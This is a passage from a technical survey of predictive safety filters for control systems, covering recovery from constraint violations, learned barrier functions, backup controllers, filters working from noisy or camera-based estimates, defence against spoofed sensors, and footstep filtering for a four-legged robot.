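3. It fixes the slacks at the values found and solves the ordinary filter problem with these relaxed limits.
4. It applies the first input of the resulting plan.

The slack problem's solution is also a valid starting point for the filter problem. Inside the safe set, all slacks are zero and the algorithm is an ordinary predictive filter with slightly tighter limits. Outside the safe set, the controller has little influence because only plans within the minimal slacks are allowed.

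The theorem assumes an exact model and no further disturbances. It also doesn't limit the damage done before the system returns to its safe set. A car can leave its lane and return, and a reactor may survive a few minutes above its temperature limit. But for the cart at 9 m and 3 m/s, the algorithm can only choose the plan with the smallest violation, and that plan assumes the cart can drive through the wall and come back.

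### A linear system and a car outside their limits

Wabersich and Zeilinger first tested the algorithm on an unstable linear system,

$$
x^+ = \begin{bmatrix} 1.05 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix}1\\0.5\end{bmatrix}u ,
$$

with both states and the input limited to ±1. The horizon was 20 steps, the margins were $\Delta_i = 0.005\,i$, and the terminal weight was 1,000. The published parameters imply that the terminal set covers about 14% of the permitted states, whereas the predictive safe set covers almost all of them. The domain of the terminal function reaches to about ±15 in the first state variable, and the recovery domain is at least as large. All the simulated runs from the edge of the recovery domain converged to the safe set.

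The second example was a car model whose state consisted of its distance from the centre line, heading, steering angle and speed. The car had to stay within 2 m of the centre line, with a target speed of 5 m/s. The filter planned 50 steps of 0.05 s ahead. The terminal set extended only about 0.35 m either side of the centre line, but the predictive safe set reached the 2 m limit for headings that didn't point away from the centre. The simulated car returned from every extreme starting point shown. In both examples, the system started outside its limits and then followed the model exactly, so neither example tested recovery with a wrong model.

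### Allowing a slower recovery

The algorithm solves two problems per step and insists on the smallest possible violation each time. Didier and Zeilinger (2025), in *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems*, need only one problem per step after an initial slack calculation. Let $H_{\text{old}}$ be the total weighted slack of the previous plan and $H_{\text{shift}}$ that of the same plan after shifting. The new plan has to satisfy

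$$
\alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\lVert\xi_i\rVert \;\le\; H_{\text{shift}} + c_\alpha\,(H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{shift}}), \qquad 0 \le c_\alpha < 1 .
$$

If the old total was 10 and shifting reduces it to 8, then $c_\alpha = 0.5$ permits any plan with a total of at most 9. The total still has to fall, but the controller gets more freedom. The method also handles bounded disturbances by planning with a tube, as in the 2018 scheme. If a larger disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set, the system converges back as long as it is still in the recovery domain and later disturbances stay within the bound. Didier and Zeilinger tested the method in simulations of a spacecraft rendezvous and a lane change.

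For linear systems there is a simpler option. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* measures how far a state is outside a convex invariant set by the scaling factor the set would need to reach it. The filter is a single quadratic program and guarantees asymptotic recovery into the set under bounded disturbances.

### Learning the function instead of the filter

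The predictive control barrier function is continuous in the state, which makes it suitable for approximation by a neural network. It also depends only on the state, not on the proposed command. The filter's output is discontinuous because, if a driver steers straight at an obstacle, a tiny change of position may switch the nearest safe command from full left to full right.

Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, solved the slack problem offline for about 11 million states of the car model above and trained a network $\hat h$ on the results. The running filter then looks only one step ahead:

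$$
\min_{u\in\mathbb{U}} \lVert u_{\text{prop}}-u\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat h(f(x,u)) - \hat h(x) \le -\Delta\hat h(x).
$$

The required decrease $\Delta\hat h$ can be set to the largest decrease that any input achieves. The problem then always has a solution, but the filter must solve a second, small optimization problem to find this decrease, and the controller has little freedom. A hand-tuned decrease of half the current value is faster to compute and less restrictive, but it may exceed what any input can achieve.

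If the network's error is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, the true function falls by at least its guaranteed decrease minus $4\epsilon$. Half of the $4\epsilon$ comes from using the network to calculate the largest decrease, and the other half from using it to check the decrease. Far from the safe set, the guaranteed decrease is larger than $4\epsilon$, so with a small enough error the system converges to a neighbourhood of the set. In the simulations, the car returned to its limits with a well-trained network but not with a poorly trained one.

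The 2024 version by Didier and Zeilinger extends the proof to disturbances and lets the designer demand only a fraction of the largest decrease. It also corrects a weakness inside the safe set, where the exact function is zero, so a small positive error in the network's output makes a safe state look unsafe. They trained the network on an extended function that is negative inside the set and measures the remaining margin. To make the effect visible, they used networks too small to fit the pendulum's data well. Inside the safe set, the network trained on the original function changed the commands 9.3 times as much as the exact algorithm did, and the one trained on the extended function changed them 3.5 times as much. When the filter demanded only 20% of the largest decrease, these factors fell to 1.9 and 1.35.

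They also simulated a miniature race car with five state variables among nine obstacles that its controller had no information about. The car avoided the obstacles from all five starting points, with an initial speed of 3 m/s. Generating the training data took 20 hours on 48 processor cores. If the network's value at the next state is zero or less, the filter passes the proposal without solving an optimization problem. The table gives average computing times.

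| | Car in a lane (2022) | Race car among obstacles (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Time step of the model | 50 ms | 20 ms |
| Exact two-stage algorithm | 177 ms | 500 ms |
| Network, largest decrease | 5.3 ms | 37 ms |
| Network, hand-tuned decrease | 3.5 ms | – |
| Network, proposal accepted at once | – | 0.26 ms |

For the race car, even the learned filter took longer than a time step whenever it had to change a command, so it could not yet run in real time on that software.

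### Simulating one fixed backup controller

A filter doesn't need to search for a plan if the designer supplies a single backup controller, such as "brake in a straight line" or "change to the empty lane". The computer simulates this controller and checks whether the system stays within its limits and reaches the terminal set. The simulation takes a predictable time and can't fail to converge. The drawback is a smaller safe set, because an optimizer can choose any sequence of inputs and the backup controller produces only one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of this kind.

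*Model predictive shielding* checks whether switching to the backup controller would still work after the original controller runs for one more update interval. If not, it switches immediately.

*gatekeeper* applies the same test to many switching times. It looks for the latest time at which switching to the backup still works, and the original controller can continue until then. It can store this time and count down to it, so it needn't repeat the search at every update.

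The safe set of a *backup CBF* contains every state from which switching immediately to the backup controller keeps the system safe. The filter simulates the backup path, imposes a CBF inequality at points along it, and solves a quadratic program for the smallest change to the command that satisfies all the inequalities. It can therefore correct a command instead of replacing it with the backup controller's input.

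The cart at 7 m and 2 m/s shows the difference. Its controller proposes full acceleration, and the backup controller brakes fully. After half a second of acceleration the cart would stop at 10.5 m, so shielding rejects the proposal and brakes at 2 m/s². gatekeeper also brakes at 2 m/s² if it checks switching times in steps of half a second, because switching later would make the cart stop even farther along. A backup CBF with $\alpha(h)=h$ returns zero acceleration, and the predictive filter allowed 1.33 m/s².

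Sometimes it is better to switch to the backup plan later. An obstacle may keep a robot in a corridor from reaching a side pocket now, although the robot could reach it after driving on for a few seconds. Shielding and backup CBFs would intervene here even if driving on is safe.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the original command unchanged in every state where shielding does, provided gatekeeper's search includes the next update interval. This follows because shielding's single switching time is then one of those that gatekeeper tries.

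The result for backup CBFs is weaker. If the CBF filter leaves the command unchanged at a state and at all nearby states in its safe set, gatekeeper accepts the command too. This is because the system can follow the original controller for at least a short time without leaving the safe set, and a switch to the backup still works at the end of that time. At the boundary of the region where the CBF filter is inactive, there may be no such period, so the result doesn't extend to every state. The result also assumes a continuous search over switching times, whereas a practical implementation tries only a grid of them.

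Kim and colleagues simulated a car on a five-lane road and a robot in a corridor with a side pocket. In the corridor, an obstacle as wide as the corridor itself moved at twice the robot's top speed. The table shows averages over five runs with random starting conditions.

| | Backup CBF | Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, original controller left alone | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
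| Corridor, goal reached | no | no | yes |
| Corridor, computing time | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Road, original controller left alone | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Road, computing time | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

In the corridor, the robot with shielding or a backup CBF kept retreating to the pocket. With gatekeeper, it waited there once, let the obstacle pass and drove to the goal. Testing all switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computation time in the corridor to 1.3 ms. Both scenarios suit gatekeeper, because the original controller is safe for long periods in which an early switch is unnecessary or impossible. Gatekeeper also has to predict what the original controller will do for several seconds (up to 10 s in the corridor), which is difficult with a human driver or an agent that is still learning.

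With all three methods, the backup controller may no longer reach the terminal set after an unmodelled push. Shielding and gatekeeper can still apply the backup controller's input, but without a guarantee that it leads back to safety.

### When only the solver fails

If a backup plan exists but the solver fails to find one, the filter can keep its safety guarantee, most simply by following the stored plan and then switching to the terminal set's controller, as in the 2018 certification scheme. This satisfies the constraints as long as the design's assumptions about disturbances hold. The only drawback is that the filter ignores the proposed inputs until the solver succeeds again. A stored plan doesn't help in the same way after an unmodelled push, because it starts from a state that the system is no longer in.

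Stopping the solver early can preserve more of the controller's influence. Any valid plan is enough for recursive feasibility, so a solver that starts from the shifted plan and moves only between valid plans can stop at any time. The longer it runs, the closer its first input gets to the controller's proposed input. Operator splitting and sequential quadratic programming can pass through invalid plans, so their plans need the same check that Hose and colleagues apply to a neural network's plans.

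Outside the safe set, stopping the solver early can also put recovery at risk. The proof for the two-stage algorithm uses the smallest possible slack, which an interrupted solver may not have found. The one-problem version by Didier and Zeilinger avoids this because its convergence proof covers every plan that satisfies the bound on the total slack. The shifted plan always satisfies this bound, so the system keeps recovering even if the solver makes no progress.

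Neither method helps if the program hangs and returns nothing. Engineers therefore add a *watchdog*, an independent timer that switches to another source of commands when an answer is late. The timer guarantees only that the machine receives some command. The constraints remain satisfied only if that command comes from a stored plan that is still valid or from a backup controller that is safe from the current state. Full braking meets this condition for the cart whenever a backup plan exists, but it may cause a car in a fast bend to lose grip. As a last resort, UPSi applies the agent's unfiltered command, which carries no safety guarantee.

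## Safety filtering with noisy measurements and cameras

A safety filter can fail if it plans from the wrong state, even with an exact model and a fast solver. The proofs so far start the plan at the system's current state, $x_0 = x(k)$, but sensors on real machines seldom give this state exactly. An encoder measures an angle but not its rate of change, and a camera gives only pixels. A program called an *observer* combines such measurements with the model to compute an estimate $\hat x(k)$, and the filter has to plan from this estimate.

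### How an estimate breaks the proof

The cart from the earlier example is moving at 2 m/s toward the wall at 10 m, and the filter has a horizon of four steps. The cart's estimated position is 7 m, but its true position is 7.05 m. When the controller proposes full acceleration, the filter returns +1.33 m/s², with a backup plan that stops the cart exactly at the wall. From the true position, the same plan would end 5 cm inside the wall.

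Recursive feasibility also fails. Half a second later, the cart is at 8.22 m and moving at 2.67 m/s. If the estimate is now off by 5 cm in the other direction, the estimated position is 8.27 m. The shifted old plan starts at 8.17 m instead, and from 8.27 m even full braking would take the cart past the wall. The optimization therefore has no solution, although the model was exact and nothing disturbed the cart.

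### Adding the estimation error to the tube

A bound on the estimation error repairs both faults. The real state $x$ differs from the planned state $z$ for two reasons:

$$
x - z = (x - \hat x) + (\hat x - z).
$$

The first term is the estimation error. The second is the estimate's deviation from the plan, which the feedback $u = v + K(\hat x - z)$ keeps small. The designer bounds each term and tightens the limits by the sum of the two bounds.

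Suppose a robot moves along a rail according to $x^+ = x + u$, with a wall at 1 m and a position estimate accurate to within 5 cm. The robot may be 5 cm closer to the wall than the estimate, so the estimate must not exceed 0.95 m. The error can swing from one extreme to the other within a step, which makes the estimate jump by 10 cm relative to the plan. With a gain of −0.5, the feedback halves a deviation of 20 cm to 10 cm, and the next jump adds at most 10 cm, so the deviation stays within 20 cm. The plan must therefore not exceed 0.75 m. If a disturbance can also move the robot by 2 cm per step, the largest jump grows to 12 cm and the largest deviation to 24 cm, which lowers the plan's limit to 0.71 m.

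Most of this margin is for replanning. Without disturbances, a robot that followed a single plan would stay within 5 cm of it, because its deviation from the plan, $d = x - z$, obeys $d^+ = 0.5\,d + 0.5\,(x-\hat x)$. The other 20 cm let the filter start each new plan anywhere within 20 cm of the latest estimate.

### A predictive filter with an observer

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, developed what was, to their knowledge, the first predictive filter that works from partial, noisy measurements. The system and its measurement $y$ are

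$$
x(k+1) = f(x(k),u(k)) + E\,w(k), \qquad y(k) = h(x(k),u(k)) + F\,w(k), \qquad \lVert w(k)\rVert \le \bar w ,
$$

where $w$ contains both the disturbances and the measurement noise. The observer predicts the next state with the model $f$ and adds a correction, which depends on the latest measurement and is zero when that measurement agrees with the prediction.

To bound the error, they use an *incremental Lyapunov function* $V_o(\hat x,x)$. It acts as a distance between the estimated and the real state, and the observer shrinks it by a fixed factor at each step, apart from the effect of $w$. If the distance is at most $\bar e(k)$ now, then at the next step it is at most

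$$
\bar e(k+1) = \rho_o\,\bar e(k) + \sigma_o(\bar w), \qquad 0 < \rho_o < 1 .
$$

In the example, $\rho_o$ is 0.67 and $\sigma_o(\bar w)$ is $2.25\,\bar w$. With $\bar w = 0.01$, the bound levels off at about 0.068.

The filter also calculates two other bounds. One uses the latest measurement and is small when the observer predicted that measurement well. The other comes from a *moving horizon estimator*, an optimization that searches for the states and disturbances that best explain the last few measurements. The filter uses the smallest of the three bounds. If that bound comes from the moving horizon estimator, the filter also uses the estimate from that estimator. Otherwise, it uses the observer's estimate.

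A second function $V_s$ measures the distance between the plan and the estimate, and $s_i$ bounds this distance at step $i$ of the plan. The filter solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{z_0,\,v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \quad & \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - \pi(\hat x(k),z_0,v_0)\rVert^2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & z_{i+1} = f(z_i,v_i), \\
& \bar e_0 = \bar e(k), \quad \bar e_{i+1} = \rho_o\,\bar e_i + \sigma_o(\bar w), \\
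& s_0 = V_s(z_0,\hat x(k)), \quad s_{i+1} = \rho_s\,s_i + \sigma_{s,o}(\bar e_i) + \sigma_{s,w}(\bar w), \\
& x \in \mathbb{X}, \;\; \pi(\hat x,z_i,v_i) \in \mathbb{U} \;\text{ for all } \hat x, x \text{ with } V_s(z_i,\hat x)\le s_i,\; V_o(\hat x,x)\le \bar e_i, \\
& (z_N,\bar e_N,s_N) \in \mathcal{S}_f ,
\end{aligned}
$$

and applies $\pi(\hat x(k),z_0,v_0)$. The feedback law $\pi$ plays the part of $v + K(\hat x - z)$ on the rail. In the recursion for $s_i$, the estimation error acts as an additional disturbance, just as the jumps of the estimate did there. (The printed problem uses a factor slightly larger than $\rho_o$ for the error bound, which only widens the tube.)

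If this problem has a solution at the start and the initial error bound is correct, the real state and input satisfy their constraints at every later step. The shifted plan remains feasible when the estimate jumps because $s_1$ already limits how far the next estimate can be from $z_1$. The next error bound can't exceed the planned $\bar e_1$, since the filter always takes the smallest bound. But the moving horizon estimate could jump further than the tube allows, so the computer has to check it and use the observer if the check fails.

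As in the 2018 scheme, the terminal set may be safe without being invariant. In that case, the filter uses the same fallback as the adaptive filter and solves the problem over only the steps left in the last full-length plan.

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a mass with a damper and a nonlinear spring. The sensor measured only the position, with an error of up to 0.01. The position had to stay within ±0.85, the velocity within ±2 and the input within ±6. The filter planned 40 steps of 0.25 s ahead, and the estimator used the past 10 steps. The mass started at 0.79, moving outwards at 0.7, so the filter had to brake in the first step. The proposed sine-wave input would have broken the position limit at once, but with the filter the mass stayed within its limits for all 60 steps. The test was favourable in that the filter was given the exact initial state, so its error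 bound started at zero.

### A robot located by an overhead camera

Position sensor noise is easier to handle when its size is known. When a neural network estimates position from a camera image, nobody knows the largest error in advance. In *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025) tested a tube MPC with such a network on a real robot, using the MPC as a complete controller rather than a safety filter.

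The robot, a ROSbot XL that can drive in any direction, moved in a 2 m by 2 m area under a camera. Software reduced each picture to an 8 by 8 pixel white block on a black background, and a small network trained on 3,000 such pictures converted it into two coordinates. A separate system supplied the heading, which the design treats as exact. Niknejad and colleagues kept 95% of the network's errors on test pictures and enclosed them in a box that extends 4.9 cm either side of its centre in one direction and 6.7 cm in the other. The box's centre is about half a centimetre from zero, so the network has a small bias, which the usual assumption of zero-mean Gaussian noise excludes.

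The design then bounds the estimation error by 10 cm and the estimate's deviation from the plan by 20 cm in each coordinate. Subtracting both bounds from the ±1 m limit, as on the rail, means the plan would have to stay within ±0.7 m. The robot started outside this range, at 0.75 m in both coordinates, so it probably ran with smaller sets than the published ones. With the published sets, the feedback alone could also need an input of 1.3, above the limit of 1.

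With a horizon of 12 steps of 0.35 s, the robot completed its task within the input limits. The total cost was 9,020, compared with 12,320 for a controller designed for Gaussian noise, whose estimates were sometimes less accurate. The safety proof requires the error to be inside the box at every step, but the box covers only 95% of errors. If one picture in twenty gives an error outside the box, independently of the others, this happens about every 7 s.

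### Obstacles from a single depth image

A network can also supply the obstacles. In the drone controller by Jacquet, Harms and Alexis (2025), in *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance*, two networks turn one depth or lidar image into a function $D(p)$, the distance from a point $p$ to the nearest visible obstacle. The MPC follows a requested velocity as closely as it can, which makes it similar to a filter. Its terminal condition is

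$$
D(p_N) - \frac{v_N^2}{2a} > r + \epsilon ,
$$

where $p_N$ and $v_N$ are the final planned position and speed, $a$ is the braking deceleration, $r$ is the drone's radius and $\epsilon$ is a margin. The drone can therefore always brake to a standstill in free space that it has seen. The networks cap $D$ at 1 m, so a drone that brakes at 4 m/s² must end every plan at less than 2.8 m/s, even in an open field.

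In forest flights, the drone avoided the trees even though the requested velocities were deliberately dangerous. The proof of recursive feasibility assumes a single, unchanging image and no network errors. In flight, each new image replaces $D$, so the old plan may run through an obstacle that the previous image didn't show. The cart had the same problem when its estimate jumped, but here the detected obstacles change instead of the estimated state.

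### Where the error bounds come from

The simplest method is to compare the network's output with the truth on validation data. Niknejad and colleagues used one box for the whole area, but perception errors often depend on where the robot is, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a polynomial in the robot's position that lies above nearly all the measured errors. In a simulated car park where the overhead camera's view was partly blocked, a polynomial fitted to 50 samples covered 91.4% of the errors at 500 new states, and one fitted to 500 samples covered 99%.

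A bound that varies with position also lets the planner account for camera error when choosing a route. The simulated car drove around the blocked area and violated a constraint in 1.6% of runs, compared with 6.5% for a planner that chose its route as if the camera were perfect. On a real TurtleBot in an office, Leeman and colleagues used a constant bound that covered 99.8% of the errors along the path, and the robot avoided the furniture in all three runs. Computing the plan took 5.8 s, which is too slow for a filter that replans at every step.

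Validation data don't guarantee how large the error is at states between the samples. A *Lipschitz* bound covers these states, based on an assumed limit on how quickly the error can change. If the error is 3 cm at a sample and changes by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre of movement, it is at most 5 cm at a point 10 cm away. Both these bounds and those from programs that analyse the network itself can be rigorous, but Leeman and colleagues find that they typically make the constraints too conservative or too irregular for an optimizer.

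*Conformal prediction* gives a probability without assuming a particular error distribution. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to whole runs. The designer records $M$ runs for which the true states are known, notes the largest estimation error in each and sorts these values. The bound is the value with rank

$$
\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .
$$

With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. In a new run, the error stays below the bound at every sampling time with a probability of at least 95%. Errors within a run may depend on each other, because each run counts as one sample. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same technique to enlarge the outlines of detected obstacles.

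The new run must be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that the joint statistics of the runs don't depend on their order. The probability is an average over runs, so if one run in twenty takes place at night and the network fails whenever it is dark, the 95% can be correct even though the bound fails on every night run. A Lipschitz argument about position doesn't help either, because the car can be in the same place in sunshine and in fog.

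A learning agent causes a similar problem even when the weather stays the same, because it visits different states as its policy changes. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the states into regions and enlarges the bound in each one. This works if the error at a given state has the same distribution under every policy. A single bound for all regions would be simpler, but according to *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), it imposes the worst-case margin even where the risk is low.

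When the assumed bound is wrong, the filter's guarantee no longer holds. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that characterizes a network's errors offline and corrects its estimates while the car is driving. The correction prevented the safety violation in 73% of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in one without it. In the rest, the error description did not fully match the network's actual behaviour.

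### Delay

A late measurement is wrong even if the sensor is perfect. At 2 m/s, a picture that is 0.1 s old places the cart 20 cm behind its real position. If the delay is known, the filter can start from the old state, simulate the commands sent since then and plan from the result. Disturbances during the delay and uncertainty about its length still add to the estimation error. If the delay varies by 20 ms, the cart's position is uncertain by another 4 cm. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors differ in rate, noise and delay. A robot with several sensors therefore has to correct for each sensor's delay separately.

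The planner in *VISION-SLS* models a one-step delay, so its tube covers whatever may happen before the image arrives. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), the delay is in the drone's response to commands. At 2 m/s, the drone flies almost half a metre in the 0.24 s before it begins to respond to a velocity command, and it then responds with a further lag of 0.5 s. Its CBF-type filter checks the distance to obstacles from a predicted position instead of the current one. The paper calls this a heuristic and states that the filter has no safety guarantee.

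### Sensors under attack

An attacker who controls a sensor can produce errors of any size, so no error bound applies to that sensor. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) protect a quadrotor from such attacks with a filter based on a control barrier function rather than a predictive filter.

The filter assumes that at most a given number of sensors are corrupted, but it does not assume which ones. If at most one of eight sensors is corrupted, the filter leaves out each sensor in turn and checks whether the recent readings from the other seven fit the drone's motion to within normal noise. Each combination that fits gives a *plausible state*. The filter then looks for the smallest change to the command that satisfies the CBF condition for every plausible state, with a margin for noise.

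In the flight tests, a Holybro X500 quadrotor had to stay within 3 m of the centre in both horizontal directions while flying a path with corners at 2.8 m. Each attack altered one of two copies of a position reading by fixing it at 2.5 m, multiplying it by 0.25, shifting it by 1.5 m or adding noise. With an ordinary CBF filter, the drone left the permitted area under every attack except added noise. After Tan and colleagues switched on the secure filter, the drone returned and stayed inside under all four attacks.

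The shift made the drone keep well away from one side of the area. A constant shift is consistent with the velocity readings, so the filter can't distinguish the true position from the false one and has to keep both inside the area.

The safety theorem assumes that the filter's problem always has a solution, which is hard to verify. When there was no solution, the drone was commanded to stop. The attacks were also artificial, because the two position readings were copies of one signal and software altered one of them. Two real sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, which would make the false reading harder to exclude. A predictive filter could use the same plausible states by accepting a command only if every plausible state has a backup plan that begins with that command. It would then have to plan for several states at every step.

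## A four-legged robot: filtering without a terminal set

The guarantee of a predictive safety filter depends on a terminal set, and nobody has a general way to compute one for a walking robot. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore equips the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, with a filter that works without a terminal set. The filter uses a physics simulator as its model and random search as its solver, but it has no proof of recursive feasibility.

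### Why walking strains the method

The standard theory of safety filters, as Wabersich and colleagues present it, assumes that the dynamics change smoothly with the state and the input. Feet break this assumption because the ground exerts no force on a foot one millimetre above it, but suddenly supports the foot on contact. If a solver linearizes the model around a foot in the air, the linearized model leaves out the force that the ground would exert on contact.

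The state also has far too many dimensions for a grid. The Go2 has 12 joints, and its body can move and turn in six ways, which makes 18 positions and 18 speeds.

Even a standstill is awkward as a terminal set, because a robot in mid-stride may need several well-placed steps to reach it. *Viable* states are those from which the robot can still avoid falling. *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017) notes that computing all of them is generally intractable, but that a bound exists for a very simple model, a weight at constant height on a massless leg. Let $x$ be the weight's horizontal distance from the foot, and $\omega=\sqrt{g/\text{height}}$. The quantity $\xi = x + \dot x/\omega$ grows by a factor $e^{\omega T}$ during a step of duration $T$, much as the lean of the inverted pendulum did. The next step can then reduce it by at most the longest step length $L$. The robot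 can keep up only if $\xi e^{\omega T} - L \le \xi$, and so

$$
\xi \le \frac{L}{e^{\omega T}-1}.
$$

With a height of 0.9 m, steps of at most 0.5 m and at least 0.3 s per step, $\xi$ may be at most about 0.30 m just after a foot lands.

*Koopman DCM* (2026) describes a predictive controller that puts such a limit on a version of $\xi$ learned from data. In simulated tests of sideways balance, a Unitree G1 humanoid fell in 45 of 90 trials without the limit and in none with it. Simple proportional feedback led to 35 falls, fewer than the predictive controller without the limit. On a two-legged robot with wheels, the limit only halved the number of falls, from 30 to 15.

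### Filtering footsteps

On the Go2, a learned policy turns the robot's state and the desired positions of its feet into target joint angles 50 times per second. A simple planner chooses foot positions for a trot that follows the user's command but ignores obstacles. The filter changes these desired foot positions, and the policy still computes the joint angles.

Shirwatkar and colleagues chose footsteps because where the feet land largely determines whether the rest of the body hits something. Footsteps also allow a slow filter. The policy can keep following the old ones while the filter, which runs at only 3 Hz, looks for new ones. Each cycle works as follows:

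1. The computer simulates the robot, including its policy, over the next five planned footsteps, or about 150 simulation steps.
2. If the simulation predicts no violation, the filter passes the planned footsteps unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it searches for safer footsteps, starting from its previous solution or, if it has none, from the planned ones.
4. It sends the first footstep to the policy.

The search maximizes

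$$
S = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\,\big(r_t - d_t - M c_t\big) + \gamma^H V(s_H).
$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward used to train the policy, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty $d_t$ grows as a foot comes too close to an obstacle, $c_t$ is 1 if any part of the robot touches one, and $M$ is large. The network $V$ replaces the terminal condition by estimating the return after the last planned step $H$. It can lower the score of a plan that ends in a bad state, but it can't rule the plan out.

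Before each search, the filter drops the first footstep of its previous solution and appends the planner's next footstep. Unlike the shifted plan in the proof of recursive feasibility, the resulting plan may be unsafe, because the added footstep may land on an obstacle.

### Searching by sampling

The basic search method is *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which needs no derivatives. Like the controller of the off-road race car, it simulates random plans in parallel and averages them. Here it uses 512 variations of the current plan, a graphics card (an RTX 3090) and the weights

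$$
w_k = e^{\lambda (S_k - S_{\max})}.
$$

The average becomes the new plan, and the filter repeats the procedure three times. The factor $\lambda$ determines how strongly the average favors plans with higher returns. A plan whose return is 1 below the best gets 14% of the best plan's weight with $\lambda=2$ and 99% with $\lambda=0.01$.

Shirwatkar and colleagues added a projection that moves any sampled foothold within 8 cm of an obstacle out to that distance. The filter also projects the final plan, since the average of a foothold to the left of an object and one to the right may lie on top of it.

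They also added momentum. If the old plan is $\mu$ and the weighted average is $\mu'$, the new plan is

$$
\mu' + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,(\mu'-\mu).
$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the plan moves 11% further than the average implies. This reduced the deviation from the planned footsteps by up to about 40% when there was time for only one iteration.

A single search can still get stuck, for instance on the wrong side of a box. The filter therefore runs 20 searches with values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 2. By analogy with physics, a low $\lambda$ corresponds to a high temperature, at which the search wanders more freely. After each iteration, neighbouring searches $i$ and $j$, with $\lambda_i < \lambda_j$, swap plans with probability

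$$
\min\big(1,\; e^{(\bar S_i-\bar S_j)(\lambda_j-\lambda_i)}\big),
$$

where $\bar S$ is a search's average return. The swap always happens if the hotter search has the better average, and sometimes happens when it doesn't.

### Fewer collisions, but not none

In simulation, the Go2 walked through clutter that imitated phones, packages and cables, which it had to avoid stepping on. With the filter, it touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps per episode, substantially fewer than without the filter. In most of these cases the planned foothold was safe, but a leg hit something on its way there or the policy took an extra, unrequested step. Projection can't prevent these contacts because it acts only on the requested footholds.

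More computation didn't help beyond a certain point. The table gives averages over 10 random seeds for the version with 20 searches. Planned violations are planning steps in which the chosen footsteps still broke a constraint in the simulation.

| Setting | Planned violations | Time steps in contact | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 12.8 | 29.5 | 130 ms |
| 3 iterations | 9.1 | 28.6 | 259 ms |
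| 6 iterations | 6.5 | 45.8 | 639 ms |
| 4 footsteps ahead | 6.5 | 31.0 | 230 ms |
| 6 footsteps ahead | 7.6 | 29.5 | 321 ms |
| 8 footsteps ahead | 7.9 | 40.2 | 797 ms |

Six iterations gave the best plans but also the most contacts, because the plans arrived late. The policy issues about 32 commands based on the old footsteps during the 639 ms it takes to get a new plan. Shirwatkar and colleagues consider this trade-off between plan quality and delay fundamental to filters that run more slowly than the controller they supervise.

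Projection improved safety more than the other additions to the search. Without it, the robot spent 42.1 time steps in contact, compared with 27.8 when the filter projected both the samples and the final plan. The learned value function, which substituted for a terminal set, kept the footsteps closer to the planned ones but reduced violations only marginally. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute this to the policy's leg movements, which the choice of footholds can't correct. The training data may also have contributed, since the network learned from the best 30% of the sampled plans, few of which ended badly.

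A CBF filter and a reachability filter both changed the footsteps more and led to more contacts than the sampling-based filter did. But those two filters modelled the robot as a unicycle, which can only steer round an object, while a legged robot can step over a cable. The comparison therefore shows the value of a detailed model in clutter, but does not show that sampling beats the other methods when all use the same model.

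In tests on the real Go2, an external computer ran the search and exchanged data with the robot over a cable. The robot stepped into gaps between objects and walked around a box and a group of poles, and all runs succeeded. A cycle took about 200 ms with six footsteps and 400 ms with eight. When a plan was late, the robot stayed upright because the policy balances the robot without help from the filter, but it could still step on an object.

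The filter needs the shape and position of every obstacle in advance, and the tests covered only flat ground. Shirwatkar and colleagues do not claim that the filter guarantees safety. The search handles all constraints as penalties, and it may return a poor plan.

### Safe footholds at two speeds

An earlier design puts the safety constraints into two controllers that run at different rates. Grandia, Taylor and colleagues (2020) used it in *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions* to make the four-legged robot ANYmal trot across stepping stones. A predictive controller plans body and leg motion at 30 Hz using a simplified model with 24 state variables. A whole-body controller then computes the motor torques at 400 Hz from the full dynamics.

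For each swinging foot, let $h$ be its distance inside a target region that shrinks to the chosen stone by the time of landing. The planner requires

$$
\dot h + \gamma h \ge 0 .
$$

If the region's edge is stationary and $\gamma$ is 5 per second, a foot 10 cm from the edge may approach it at up to 0.5 m/s, and a foot 2 cm away at up to 0.1 m/s. Torques directly change the foot's acceleration, so the fast controller needs a condition on the second derivative of $h$. It enforces $\dot h_e + \kappa h_e \ge 0$, where $h_e = \dot h + \gamma h$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant.

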